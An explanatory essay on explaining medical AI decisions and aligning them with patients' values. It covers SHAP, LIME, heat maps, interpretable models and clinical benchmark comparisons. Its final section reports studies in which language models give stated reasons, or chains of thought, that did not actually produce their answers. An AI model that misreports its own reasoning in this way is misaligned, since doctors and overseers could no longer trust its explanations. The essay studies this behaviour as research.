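# Explaining medical AI decisions and keeping them in line with patients' values

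## What does it mean to explain a medical AI's decision, or to align it with a patient's values?

Medical artificial intelligence is software that learns patterns from health records, medical images or text and applies them to patient care. Much of it works as clinical decision support, which gives a clinician a prediction or recommendation about a particular patient and leaves the decision to the clinician. Some now interacts with patients directly. Doctors, patients and regulators tend to want somebody to be able to explain why the software gave a particular answer, and they want that answer to suit the patient. These requests often come together, but explaining how the software reached its output is different from justifying a medical procedure, such as putting a needle into a patient's chest.

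### The systems

A risk score is software that uses a patient's record, including items such as age, blood results and past admissions, to estimate the probability of an event such as death, readmission or a sudden decline on the ward. Some risk scores are short equations. Others are machine-learning models that combine many variables, though Baydili, Tasci and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, note that these have not consistently beaten well-specified statistical models.

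An image classifier takes a scan, skin photograph or tissue slide and returns a label or a probability, such as "pneumonia" or "80% likely to be malignant". Nearly all current ones are deep neural networks, long chains of simple calculations with adjustable settings. Training adjusts these settings until the network's outputs match the labels on a set of example images. The network works from the pixels of these images, without anyone telling it to look for features such as a ragged edge or a dark patch.

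Language models are the newest and least specialised kind of medical AI. They learn by predicting the next word across an enormous body of text, and their developers then tune them with examples and ratings from people. A doctor can ask one for a list of possible diagnoses, and a patient can ask the same model whether to worry about a cough. Developers also use them to build agents, which act in several steps instead of answering once. *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents* (Ferber, Hilgers and colleagues, 2026) presents an agent called MIRA that works inside an isolated copy of a hospital's record system. It questions a simulated patient by chat, orders blood tests and scans, reads the results, and then prescribes drugs, books surgery or admits the patient, choosing among more than 85,000 options. An agent's decisions to order or skip each test need explaining, as well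 as its final diagnosis.

### What "expert-level" means

An expert-level system performs a defined clinical task at least as well as specialists in it. Image classifiers have matched health professionals on some tasks for a while. The comparisons from 2026 mostly involve language models and cover more of a doctor's work.

*Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026) compared the likely diagnoses that OpenAI's o1 model and two attending (senior) physicians gave from the written records of 76 emergency patients at a Boston hospital. Two other physicians scored the diagnoses without knowing their source. At triage, when least is known about a patient, the model gave the right diagnosis or one very close to it in 67.1% of cases, compared with 55.3% and 50.0% for the two physicians. The gap was smaller at admission, when the model scored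 81.6% and the physicians 78.9% and 69.7%. Newer models had replaced o1 by the time the paper was published, so these figures probably understate what current models can do.

AI systems have also done well at choosing treatments, which is harder to score than diagnosis. In *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management* (2026), Liévin, Palepu and colleagues compared Google's AMIE system with 21 primary care physicians in 100 acted cases, each with three visits held by text chat. Specialists judged AMIE's plan appropriate in 95% of cases after the first visit and 98% after the third, compared with 72% and 81% for the physicians. In diagnosis, MIRA was correct in 87.8% of 311 simulated emergency cases, compared with 78.1% for four board-certified physicians with the same tools.

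Microsoft's MAI-DxO system had the widest margin over doctors. *AI outperforms doctors in simulated medical diagnosis* (ICT&health, 2026) reports that it solved 83.2% of 304 difficult cases from a medical journal, while doctors solved 36.1%. Those doctors were generalists, though, and such cases would often go to a specialist, so the result is impressive but doesn't show that the system outperforms specialists. On 325 ordinary emergency records, the doctors scored higher than they had on the journal cases, at 46.8%, but the system still reached 80.3%.

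All of these tests ran on text. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* lists what a physician at the bedside can observe and a text-only model cannot, including the patient's gait, skin colour, breathing and the feel of the abdomen. Physicians in the comparisons above worked from the same text as the model, which made the comparison even but removed much of the information doctors normally use. The cases were also more clear-cut than real ones. MIRA's patients were chatbots that answered from old discharge summaries, and all of them had one of eight diagnoses. AMIE's were actors following scripts with definite answers, which leaves out decisions on which two sensible patients would choose differently.

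Performance on one task is also a poor guide to performance on another. Rao, Esmail and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*, tested 21 language models on 29 standard cases and found them consistently weakest at differential diagnosis (listing the diseases that could account for the symptoms) and stronger on final diagnosis and management. The system's advice did not determine anyone's treatment in any of these comparisons, so they cannot show whether it would have improved patients' outcomes. Developers have tested few medical AI devices for their effect on outcomes.

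Even with those limits, the results affect how a doctor can check the system. If the system is right more often than the doctor on a given task, the doctor can no longer conclude from a disagreement that the system has made a mistake. The doctor needs some other way to tell, and an explanation is the obvious candidate.

### A lung nodule and two questions

Suppose a 74-year-old's chest scan shows a nodule, a small spot in the lung that could be an early cancer or a harmless scar. A model estimates a 25% chance of cancer. The doctor can arrange a biopsy now, which means taking a sample of the nodule, usually with a needle, at some risk of bleeding or a collapsed lung. The doctor can also wait and repeat the scan in a few months. Waiting spares the needle for a patient who probably doesn't have cancer, but it gives any cancer time to grow. The software recommends a biopsy.

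One can ask why the model said 25%. One can also ask why biopsy is the right course for this person.

*Medical Artificial Intelligence and Human Values* (Yu, Healey and colleagues, 2024) traces the distinction to medical decision analysis, a method that goes back to the 1950s. An analyst lists the possible choices and the outcomes each could lead to, then assigns every outcome a probability and, separately, a utility, meaning how good or bad that outcome would be for the patient. The best choice depends on both, but the scan provides information only about the probabilities.

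Two patients with the same scan and medical history could want different things. One watched a brother die of lung cancer, can't sleep for worrying about the spot, and wants an answer this week. The other is tired of hospitals and would rather live with uncertainty than risk a collapsed lung. A complete explanation of the model's 25% estimate would be the same for both, so it can't settle which of them should have the biopsy. But both will use the estimate to decide, so they have good reason to ask what it is based on and whether the model mistook an old scar for something new.

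The question about the 25% concerns explanation, and the question about the biopsy concerns values. The discussion below covers how explanation and values affect each other.

### Explaining the number

Explaining a medical AI's decision means telling a person why the system produced a particular output. An example is "The figure is high mainly because of the nodule's size, its ragged edge and your years of smoking."

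Interpretable models hardly need a separate explanation, because a person can follow directly how the inputs become the output. Yu and colleagues discuss a familiar example, the equation that laboratories use to estimate kidney function from the patient's age, sex and blood level of creatinine, a waste product. Anyone with a calculator can rework it. If the nodule model were interpretable in this way, the doctor could redo the calculation without the smoking and see the figure drop. Yu and colleagues place large language models at the other extreme, calling them "inscrutable" because nobody can trace how a question leads to the response. GPT-3, an early and by now small example, has 175 billion adjustable numbers.

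For an opaque model, developers often add a post hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after the model has given its output. For a scan, this is commonly a heat map, a coloured overlay on the regions that supposedly counted most. The explanation is worth believing only if it is faithful, meaning that it identifies what actually drove the output. For example, a heat map might highlight a nodule when the model was responding to a mark that the cancer clinic's scanner leaves in the corner of every image. The heat map would look sensible to the doctor, who would not learn of the model's mistake from it.

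Language models can give their own explanations in words. Many write out a chain of thought, step-by-step reasoning that comes before or alongside the answer, and it can read very well. In another of their experiments, Brodeur and colleagues had physicians grade written reasoning on a ten-point scale designed for doctors' notes. The model got full marks on 78 of 80 responses, and attending physicians on 28 of 80. But the scale grades only the write-up, so a model with full marks could still have reached its diagnosis by a different process from the one it wrote down.

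Justification means giving reasons why a recommendation is right for this patient, whether or not they describe how the system reached it. AMIE cites a clinical guideline for each item in its treatment plans. Liévin and colleagues offer these citations as a source of "interpretability and traceability", and a doctor can use them to check that a treatment is sound. But they mostly provide justification, since a guideline can support a plan without having caused it. For the nodule, a doctor might say, "Biopsy is a reasonable step at this level of risk, and you've told me you would rather know." That could be a good reason to go ahead even if the model's workings remain unknown.

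### Fitting the advice to the patient

The doctor's last sentence relied on something the patient had said. Medical ethics commonly explains why it should using four principles. Autonomy is respect for the patient's own informed choice, and it supports letting the patient decide. Beneficence means doing the patient good, in this case by catching a cancer early. Nonmaleficence means avoiding harm, such as puncturing a healthy lung. Justice concerns fair treatment and the fair sharing of resources, and it matters here if, for example, the model is less accurate for people unlike those in its training data. The framework does not rank the four principles, so when they conflict, somebody has to decide which takes priority.

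In shared decision-making, the clinician and the patient weigh the options together, using the evidence and the patient's values. The doctor explains that the chance of cancer is about one in four, describes the risks of a biopsy, and asks how the patient would feel about waiting three months. Liévin and colleagues point out that two doctors may reasonably reach different decisions about the same patient because circumstances differ. Software that begins by recommending a biopsy has ranked the options before the doctor and patient have had this conversation.

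Value alignment is the fit between the priorities reflected in a system's recommendations and those of the people it is meant to serve. Recommendations can reflect priorities that nobody has stated. Ferber and colleagues gave a modified version of the MIRA agent 40 cases of pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. Half the patients needed to be admitted to hospital and half could go home. The agent admitted everyone who needed admission and about three in ten of those who didn't. In effect, it accepted some unnecessary hospital stays to avoid sending home anyone who needed a bed. Many patients would make the same trade, but someone who dreads hospitals or the manager of a full ward might not.

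It is also not always clear whose priorities should count. Yu and colleagues describe a short but healthy 14-year-old boy whose growth hormone level is near the disputed cut-off for treatment. His doctor may think two years of daily injections are not worthwhile for little or no extra height, while the boy may want even two centimetres, and the insurer has its own view. The researchers could steer GPT-4's advice on this same case toward the view of the doctor, the insurer or the parents by telling it to take that party's role.

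In principle, a clinician stands between such advice and the patient. Human oversight means arrangements that let people check, override, stop or correct a system, and it depends on their willingness to disagree with it. Automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when one's own evidence contradicts it, works against that willingness. For example, a radiologist might find an old scan on which the nodule looks exactly the same, a reassuring sign, and still send the patient for biopsy because the software recommended it. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) reports both the benefit and the danger from the same kind of tool. The radiologist could defer to the software's 25% figure, its recommendation to biopsy, or both. The radiologist can check the figure against the old scan but can check the recommendation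 only by asking the patient, which a doctor who has already accepted it may not think to do.

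## Why is it hard to say why a risk score or image model gave its answer?

A hospital with its own copy of the lung nodule model could print out every calculation behind the 25% estimate, but the doctor would learn almost nothing from the printout. Publishing the models that some companies keep secret wouldn't solve this problem, because nobody knows how to shorten a deep network's calculation into something a person can read without losing part of what the network does.

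### How a network spreads out a decision

An image network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies each number from the layer before it by a weight (a setting that training adjusts), adds up the results and passes the total on, often after replacing a negative total with zero. The first layer works on pixel brightness, and its units tend to respond to edges and spots. Later layers combine these responses into more complicated patterns, and the last layer turns the patterns into a score for each diagnosis. EfficientNetV2-S, a fairly small network that some radiology researchers use, has about 20 million weights.

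None of those weights stands for "ragged edge" or "old scar". Training adjusts them all together, and nothing in that process favours giving each one a separate role. One unit may respond to a rib in one scan and to the border of a nodule in another, while thousands of other units also respond to the border. The effect of any single weight depends on how the rest of the network processes that image. Researchers have built tools called sparse autoencoders to separate these overlapping patterns, mostly for language models.

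Risk scores have fewer inputs than image models, and each input has a clinical name, but they can be just as hard to follow. A common kind adds up the outputs of several hundred small decision trees, each a short series of questions such as "is the lactate above 2?" A single tree is easy to read, but when hundreds are added together, a high lactate can have a different effect on the score for almost every combination of age, blood pressure and kidney function.

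Post hoc methods replace the full calculation with a summary short enough to read, such as a list of the inputs that mattered most, and different methods leave out different parts of the calculation.

### Dividing up a risk score

Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced SHAP, the most common method for explaining risk scores, in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. *Explainable AI in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Abbas, Jeong and Lee, 2025) reviewed 62 studies and found that they used SHAP most often. SHAP borrows the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payout fairly among players who earned it together. It treats the patient's measurements as the players and the model's prediction as the payout.

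Suppose a model uses blood pressure and lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues are short of oxygen, to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Without either input, the model gives a risk of 0.10, its average across patients. With this patient's lactate alone it gives 0.30, with blood pressure alone 0.20, and with both 0.60. The credit for each input depends on which one the model receives first, so SHAP calculates each input's credit in both orders and averages the two.

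| Order | Credit to lactate | Credit to blood pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Lactate first | 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20 | 0.60 − 0.30 = 0.30 |
| Blood pressure first | 0.60 − 0.20 = 0.40 | 0.20 − 0.10 = 0.10 |
| Average | 0.30 | 0.20 |

The starting risk of 0.10 plus the credits of 0.30 and 0.20 gives 0.60, the model's prediction. For any number of inputs, the credit for input *i* is:

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

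*F* is the set of all inputs, *S* is any group of them that leaves out *i*, and *v(S)* is the model's average prediction given only the inputs in *S*. The term in square brackets is the change in that average when *i* is added to *S*. The fraction is the share of all possible orders of the inputs in which exactly those in *S* come before *i*. With two inputs, it is always one half.

Lundberg and Lee showed that only this formula meets three conditions together. The credits must add up to the prediction, an absent input must get no credit, and an input's credit must not fall if the model changes so that the input contributes at least as much as before in every combination of inputs.

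The proof assumes that the values of *v* are known, but in practice they are hard to get. Most models can't run with the blood pressure missing, so the software fills the gap with values from other patients and averages the resulting predictions. The usual shortcut assumes that the inputs vary independently, but very sick patients often have high lactate and low blood pressure together. The software may therefore be averaging predictions for combinations that rarely occur. Twenty inputs also form more than a million possible groups, so the software usually samples them.

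Even exact credits are easy to misread. A doctor who sees "lactate: +0.30" might think that the prediction would fall by 0.30 without the lactate result. In this model it would fall by 0.40, from 0.60 to 0.20, because the inputs have a joint effect. SHAP splits that effect between them without showing that it exists. It would give the same credits for a model with no joint effect that predicted 0.40 from lactate alone, 0.30 from blood pressure alone and 0.60 from both.

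The credits also don't show what is making the patient ill. High lactate is mainly a sign of illness, and lowering it without treating the infection would not cure the sepsis. Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, defend explanation methods but accept that these generally don't provide evidence about treatment effects. *To explain or not to explain?* warns that clinicians may still mistake such correlations for causes. A doctor choosing between fluids and a drug to raise blood pressure needs to know what each would do for the patient, and the 0.30 and 0.20 don't contain that information.

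### Fitting a simple model around one patient

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) proposed LIME, which builds a small, readable model that approximates the original one for patients similar to the one in question. LIME first breaks the case into recognisable pieces, such as symptoms in a record or patches of an image. It then makes thousands of copies with some pieces missing and runs the original model on each. The small model is a weighted sum of a handful of pieces, fitted to these results, with the copies closest to the real patient counting most. In the paper's example, a model predicts flu, and LIME lists sneezing and headache as evidence for it and the absence of fatigue as evidence against.

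Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged two limits of their method. If the original model behaves in a complicated way even among very similar patients, no simple sum will describe it faithfully. The pieces used to build the explanation may also be unsuitable. They gave the example of a model that labels brownish photographs "retro", which no list of image patches could explain because the colour is everywhere. A scanner that makes every image slightly brighter would cause the same difficulty in a hospital.

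LIME and SHAP both produce a list of credits that add up, but Lundberg and Lee pointed out that LIME's rule for weighting the altered copies was a matter of judgement. With its usual settings, LIME does not reproduce the Shapley values, so the two methods can give different lists for the same patient.

### Heat maps and altered images

Researchers call heat maps saliency maps and make them in several ways. The simplest method calculates how much the model's score would change if each pixel became slightly brighter, then colours the pixels with the largest effect. The raw result is often speckled and hard to read. Grad-CAM, one of the most common methods in radiology, works with larger regions. Many image networks have a stack of coarse grids near the end, each recording where some learned pattern appears in the scan. Grad-CAM measures how strongly each grid affects the score for the diagnosis,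 adds the grids together weighted by that effect, and stretches the result over the original image.

A heat map can show which part of an image affected a network's answer, but not which feature of that part mattered. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gives the example of a photograph of a husky. The maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" looked essentially the same, both highlighting the dog. Similarly, a bright patch over a nodule could mean that the model responded to its ragged edge, its size or a blood vessel passing behind it.

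Counterfactual images come closer to answering that question. The software alters the scan until the model changes its answer, while trying to keep the changes small and the picture realistic. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (2026), a review for radiologists, describes a high-risk mammogram whose altered version might have a smaller or smoother lesion. For the nodule, the doctor might see the same lung with a rounder spot and an estimate of 5%. The comparison is real because the model has scored both images. But many alterations could lower the estimate, and the software shows only one or a few. It may also change several features at once, making the spot both rounder and fainter. If the constraint on realism is too weak, the software can change the model's answer with an alteration too faint for anyone to see.

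### Testing the explanations

A convincing heat map may have little to do with the model. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this by replacing the weights of trained image networks with random numbers, layer by layer, until nothing the networks had learned was left. An explanation of what a network learned should then change completely. Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM did change, but Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM kept producing almost the same pictures, which looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines objects without any training.

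A second test used networks trained on shuffled labels, which is like assigning diagnoses to CT scans at random. A map that stays the same when the labels are shuffled cannot be explaining how scans relate to diagnoses. Some maps still highlighted plausible parts of the image.

*Sanity Checks* became the standard citation against heat maps, but its results depend partly on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeated the approach with images that each contained two objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided Backpropagation, which had failed the original test, highlighted the right object and passed. Even when a method passes, its map can depend on the model's weights and still misrepresent how the model uses the image.

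*Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2022) compared heat maps from seven methods with radiologists' outlines of ten findings. One measure was the hit rate, the share of cases in which the hottest point of the map fell inside the radiologists' outline. Grad-CAM was generally the best of the seven, but its hit rate was about 29% lower than that of a separate group of radiologists, and the gap was widest for lung lesions. The model was excellent at detecting whether an X-ray contained a tube, pacemaker or other device, yet the hottest point landed on the device only 36% of the time.

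Newer results are mixed. In *MedicalPatchNet*, Wienholt, Kuhl and colleagues (2026) tested a more recent network on the same set of marked X-rays and got an average hit rate of 0.376 for Grad-CAM, against 0.814 for radiologists. The 2026 review for radiologists reports scores of 0.30 to 0.41 for three methods on a similar test with mammograms. *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* (February 2026) reports much better results. The hottest point fell in the right place for 91% of 912 lung images, and the overlap with the radiologists' outlines was 0.72, where 1 is a perfect match. The cancer classifier in *Browser-Based Multi-Cancer Classification Framework Using Depthwise Separable Convolutions for Precision Diagnostics* (December 2025) had an overlap of only 0.08, yet the paper presents its sample heat maps as compelling evidence that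 the model had learned real signs of disease. A few selected heat maps are therefore a poor substitute for measuring the overlap.

A heat map can score low against radiologists' outlines and still be faithful, meaning that it shows what the network used. Wienholt and colleagues imagine a network that detects fractures entirely from the letter "R" or "L" that technicians place on an X-ray to mark the patient's side. A faithful map would highlight the letter and score zero. A map that coloured bones at random would sometimes hit the fracture and score higher. Comparison with radiologists measures whether an explanation is plausible, but the doctor also needs to know whether it is faithful.

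Real models take shortcuts of this kind, and explanations sometimes expose them. When one of Wienholt and colleagues' networks wrongly reported a collapsed lung, all four explanation methods they compared highlighted a chest tube. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with such a tube, so the two often appear together in training images. *Causality in Explainable AI*, from the British research group CHAI, shows a brain scan that a model correctly labelled as containing a tumour, but apparently on the basis of the patient's eyeball, which a check on accuracy alone would not have revealed.

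### When explanations disagree

A doctor who runs two explanation methods on the same case may get two different explanations. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used these methods at work, and 21 had often encountered such disagreements. The researchers then compared six methods on four datasets, none of them medical. One measure was the share of top-ranked inputs that two explanations had in common. If SHAP and LIME each list five reasons for a sepsis alert and three appear on both lists, the agreement is 0.6.

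Agreement between the methods varied widely. For a model that sorted news articles, most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than a tenth of the top words. On photographs, LIME and a version of SHAP ranked image regions very similarly, with a correlation of about 0.90, but two gradient-based methods that worked on single pixels had a correlation of 0.001, or practically none. The methods also tended to disagree more on more complex models. In 86% of responses to a follow-up survey, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or did not know what to do.

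A model's answer is hard to explain partly because explanation methods measure different things. In the sepsis example, lactate contributes 0.20 if the model receives it first, 0.40 if last, and 0.30 on average. All three figures are correct, but a doctor who sees only one, labeled "importance", cannot tell which it is.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposed training models so that different methods give more similar explanations. This would spare users some confusion, although two methods can agree and both be unfaithful. The 2026 review for radiologists is more cautious. If one map highlights a mass and another the edge of the image, it advises against simply picking the one that looks right, since this would only confirm what the radiologist already believed. It recommends looking at validation data, reporting the problem to the supplier and judging the case independently.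 That is sensible, but it means setting the explanations aside in the cases where the doctor most wanted one. Developers could find out in advance how often explanations conflict, but few do. Abbas and colleagues found that the studies they reviewed rarely tested whether explanations were faithful.

### Can an explanation support a single decision?

In 2021 the computer scientist Marzyeh Ghassemi and two colleagues argued that current explanation methods cannot justify individual medical decisions. Cinà and colleagues set out the argument in order to answer it. A heat map shows which region of an image mattered but not why, so the user has to infer the reason by intuition. A radiologist who sees colour over the nodule will naturally assume that the model responded to the features a radiologist would notice. Nothing on the screen supports that assumption, so the map makes the radiologist more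 confident without providing a real check. Another group of critics, quoted in HealthExec's *Explainable AI’s pros ‘not what they appear’*, calls the result "ersatz understanding".

Ghassemi and colleagues still saw a use for explanations when developers study a model across thousands of cases. A developer can see that the model keeps highlighting chest tubes, then remove the tubes from the images and test whether its accuracy drops. For an individual patient, the researchers put more trust in thorough testing of the model's performance than in explanations. Doctors already prescribe some drugs because trials have shown that they help, even though nobody fully understands how.

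Cinà and colleagues reply that the argument applies mainly to images. Unlike a single pixel, a glucose value in a patient's record has a clear meaning, so a doctor can judge whether it is a sensible reason for a prediction. They also compare an explanation to an imperfect medical test. Doctors already weigh a worrying scan against a reassuring blood result, and they could weigh an explanation in the same way. If it shows that the model gave no weight to a result the doctor finds alarming, the doctor has a specific reason to discount the prediction.

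The distinction between images and records is sound but answers only part of the objection. Knowing what "lactate" means does not make a credit of 0.30 faithful, and two quite different models can produce the same credits. In a single case, the clearest use of an explanation is probably to give the doctor a reason to reject the output. If a nurse has entered a lactate of 20 instead of 2.0, a list with lactate far at the top will lead the doctor to the mistake. A heat map could do something similar by highlighting a label in the corner of the scan. A sensible-looking explanation is much weaker evidence for accepting the output, because an unfaithful one can look just as sensible.

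Cinà and colleagues say that a model can be both tested in a trial and explained. Trials are slow and expensive, and their patients often differ from those in ordinary practice, so it helps to discard an implausible model before starting one. They also question the comparison with drugs. Hospitals let only trained staff operate X-ray machines, partly because the operator has to recognise when the machine is going wrong. Whether explanations help clinicians do this is a separate question. In *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026) found that heat maps and similar methods improved clinicians' opinions more clearly than their decisions.

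### Using a model that people can read

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, concludes instead from the weaknesses of post hoc methods that high-stakes decisions should rely on interpretable models wherever possible. "Explanations must be wrong," she writes, because an explanation that matched the original model perfectly would be that model, and the opaque one would be unnecessary. If an explanation matches the model for nine patients in ten, a doctor can't tell whether it does so for the current patient. Ribeiro and colleagues had accepted that a short explanation could not be completely faithful, and suggested measuring how well it matches the model on cases similar to the patient and showing the user that figure. This would help, but the figure would be an average over artificial variations of the patient's data.

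Rudin's argument about information outside the model is harder to answer. A recent seizure alone can raise a patient's lactate. If the sepsis score is a short sum, the doctor can see how many points came from lactate and subtract them. With an opaque score, the doctor knows that 0.60 is probably too high but not by how much. A SHAP value doesn't settle this, because the right correction in the earlier example could be 0.40 or 0.30, depending on the model.

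The best-known medical case for interpretable models concerns pneumonia. In the 1990s, researchers in the United States trained several models, including a neural network, to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that low-risk patients could stay at home. One model, a readable set of rules, linked asthma to a lower risk of death. This pattern was real, because hospitals knew that asthma made pneumonia dangerous and often sent these patients straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment helped them survive. A system that used the rule to decide on admission might have sent them home. The neural network was more accurate than the simpler models, but the researchers decided not to use it on patients because it had probably learned the same pattern and might have learned others that nobody could see.

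Rich Caruana, who had worked on the project, returned to the problem with colleagues in 2015. Their new model added up a separate curve for each input, along with a few curves for pairs of inputs. A doctor could look at the asthma term, see that it wrongly lowered the predicted risk, and remove it. The model was about as accurate as the opaque methods they compared it with.

Testing the original network on more patients from the same hospitals would not have revealed the danger, because asthma patients there did survive more often. This is a serious problem for anyone who relies on accuracy tests alone. But the case doesn't show that an interpretable model is necessary. A SHAP summary over all the patients would probably also have shown asthma lowering the predicted risk, and Ghassemi and colleagues accept that kind of use. With either method, someone with medical knowledge would have had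 to look at the pattern and realise what was wrong with it.

### Does readability cost accuracy?

Many researchers assume that an interpretable model must be less accurate, and Abbas and colleagues describe this trade-off as a major problem. Rudin calls it a myth, at least for tables of meaningful measurements such as blood results and diagnoses. She writes that complex and simple methods often perform about equally well once the data has been carefully prepared. In her work on failures in New York's electricity grid, the methods differed by at most 1%. Being able to read the models helped her team find mistakes in the data, which improved accuracy more than changing the method would have.

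The medical evidence on data in tables mostly supports Rudin's claim. Examples include Caruana's pneumonia model and a readable stroke model, cited by Cinà and colleagues, that matched the most accurate machine-learning methods. Baydili and colleagues also found that machine-learning risk scores have not consistently beaten good statistical models. Still, the original pneumonia network did outperform the simple models of its day, and Rudin's claim depends on somebody preparing the data well. A hospital choosing a risk score can reasonably ask the developer to build a readable version too and report the difference in accuracy. If the difference is small, the hospital has little reason to accept the opaque version.

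Images are harder to explain because a single pixel has no clinical meaning and nobody could read a formula over 260,000 of them. As a compromise, Wienholt and colleagues developed MedicalPatchNet, which cuts a chest X-ray into 64 squares, scores each one separately with the same network, and averages the scores. Mapping how much each square contributed to the answer requires no post hoc method, because those contributions are part of the calculation. They compared it with an ordinary version of the same network using AUROC, the probability that a model gives a higher score to a random patient who has a condition than to one who doesn't. The average AUROC for ten findings was 0.907 for the patch model and 0.908 for the ordinary one. Across all 14 categories, the averages were 0.902 and 0.911, and the patch model's clearest loss was on pneumonia.

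This is good evidence that imaging models can be made somewhat interpretable with little loss of performance, though the interpretability is limited. The patch model cannot combine signs from distant parts of the chest, such as an enlarged heart and fluid in both lungs. Wienholt and colleagues also trained two more ambitious models that classify an image by comparing its parts with typical examples, which would give a doctor reasons closer to a radiologist's own. Both did worse than the patch model, as one hardly beat chance and the other worked for only a few of the findings. Inside each square, MedicalPatchNet is still an ordinary opaque network. For the 74-year-old's nodule, a model built on the same plan could show that the 25% came from the square containing the nodule and not from a mark in the corner of the scan. The doctor still wouldn't know whether the network had responded to a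 ragged edge or an old scar.

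## When a language model gives its reasons, are they the real ones?

A doctor who asks a language model about the 74-year-old's nodule gets reasons in ordinary sentences instead of a heat map or a list of credits. The model might write that the nodule is large, that its edge is ragged and that the patient smoked for decades. These reasons could all be true and be good grounds for a biopsy, even if the answer came mostly from the words "probable lung cancer" in the referral letter. Reading the explanation closely wouldn't reveal this, so researchers have to change the model's input and see whether the answer changes, or examine the calculations inside the model.

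### How the reasons and the answer come apart

A language model writes "because the edge is ragged" the same way it writes everything else, by repeatedly picking a likely continuation of the text so far. This procedure doesn't require the model to check how it arrived at "biopsy", and its training favours explanations that read like good ones.

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, describe an experiment in which Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. Researchers traced the calculation inside the model and found that it relied partly on something like a lookup table, which gave the rough result of adding a number near 36 to a number near 60. When they asked the model how it had got the correct answer, it described the school method of adding the digits and carrying the one, without mentioning the lookup table.

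Models do many calculations in parallel, but a written explanation has to follow a single line of reasoning. While processing a case, a model might match the wording to a familiar exam question, factor in the patient's age and compare the patient with a typical case of the disease, all at once. An explanation that describes only one of these would be incomplete even if every sentence in it were accurate.

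A chain of thought is more likely to be the model's real reasoning than an explanation it writes afterwards. The model reads its earlier steps as it writes the answer, so those steps can affect the answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes faithful reasoning as a path from the question through the written steps to the answer. But even when the model writes out steps, it can draw its answer directly from the question, and the steps may then make no difference.

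### Deleting the cited facts

One way to test a model's explanation is to remove a fact it cites and ask the question again. If the model relied on that fact, its answer might change.

*Faithful or Just Plausible* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models' answers depended on the reasons they gave. ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini Pro 2.5 answered 100 questions from MedQA, a collection in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Each model gave up to five reasoning steps and supported each with a short quotation from the question. The researchers then blacked out one quotation at a time, which changed the answer for only about 10% of the steps.

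The researchers also found that deletions corrected wrong answers at a higher rate than they spoiled right ones, which they took as likely evidence that the models were rationalising. This comparison is weak because ChatGPT-5 had only eight wrong answers to correct. Overall, the deletions slightly lowered all three models' accuracy.

Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, ran a similar test on six models, including GPT-4o-mini and Google's medical model MedGemma, with 150 MedQA questions. They asked each model which clinical concepts had led to its answer, then removed the concepts from the question one by one. Their causal faithfulness score is the share of cited concepts whose removal changes the answer:

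$$\mathrm{CFS}(q,m)=\frac{\left|\{c\in C: A(q\setminus c)\neq A(q)\}\right|}{|C|}$$

*C* is the set of concepts that model *m* cites for question *q*. *A(q)* is the model's answer to the full question, and *A(q∖c)* is its answer after the researchers remove concept *c*.

Their worked example is a newborn girl with a small jaw, a cleft palate and a heart defect, whose mother had been exposed to lithium and had a history of alcohol use disorder. The question asks what further tests would most likely find. GPT-4o-mini chose a low level of parathyroid hormone, because it took the baby to have DiGeorge syndrome, a genetic disorder. It cited five concepts:

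| Concept removed | GPT-4o-mini's answer |
|---|---|
| Unusual physical features | Unchanged |
| Heart defect | Changed |
| Mother's substance use | Unchanged |
| DiGeorge syndrome | Changed |
| Low parathyroid hormone | Changed |

Three of the five removals changed the answer, so the score is 3/5, or 0.60. Bolla and colleagues call the other two concepts post hoc rationalisations. The score makes the example look simpler than it is, because DiGeorge syndrome and low parathyroid hormone are the model's conclusions, not findings in the baby. The researchers don't show which words they deleted to remove these two concepts.

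Across all six models, only 23.3% of the cited concepts passed the test. The average score was 0.212 for correct answers and 0.398 for wrong ones, so the models' stated reasons seemed to matter less when their answers were correct.

### What an unchanged answer can prove

The other 76.7% of cited concepts may still have contributed to the answers. The newborn's cleft palate and her heart defect both point towards DiGeorge syndrome. A paediatrician who had used both could still make the same diagnosis with only one of them. If any one of three clues in a question is enough, a model that used all three would score zero.

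The Shapley values behind SHAP handle this case better. When either of two clues is sufficient, SHAP gives each half the credit, because each settles the answer when it is added first. Deleting one clue at a time measures only what that clue adds when it is added last, which is nothing. *A Rubric Landscape for Evaluating Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo, 2026) makes the same objection to the test used by Afolabi and colleagues, who themselves describe their 10% as a lower bound.

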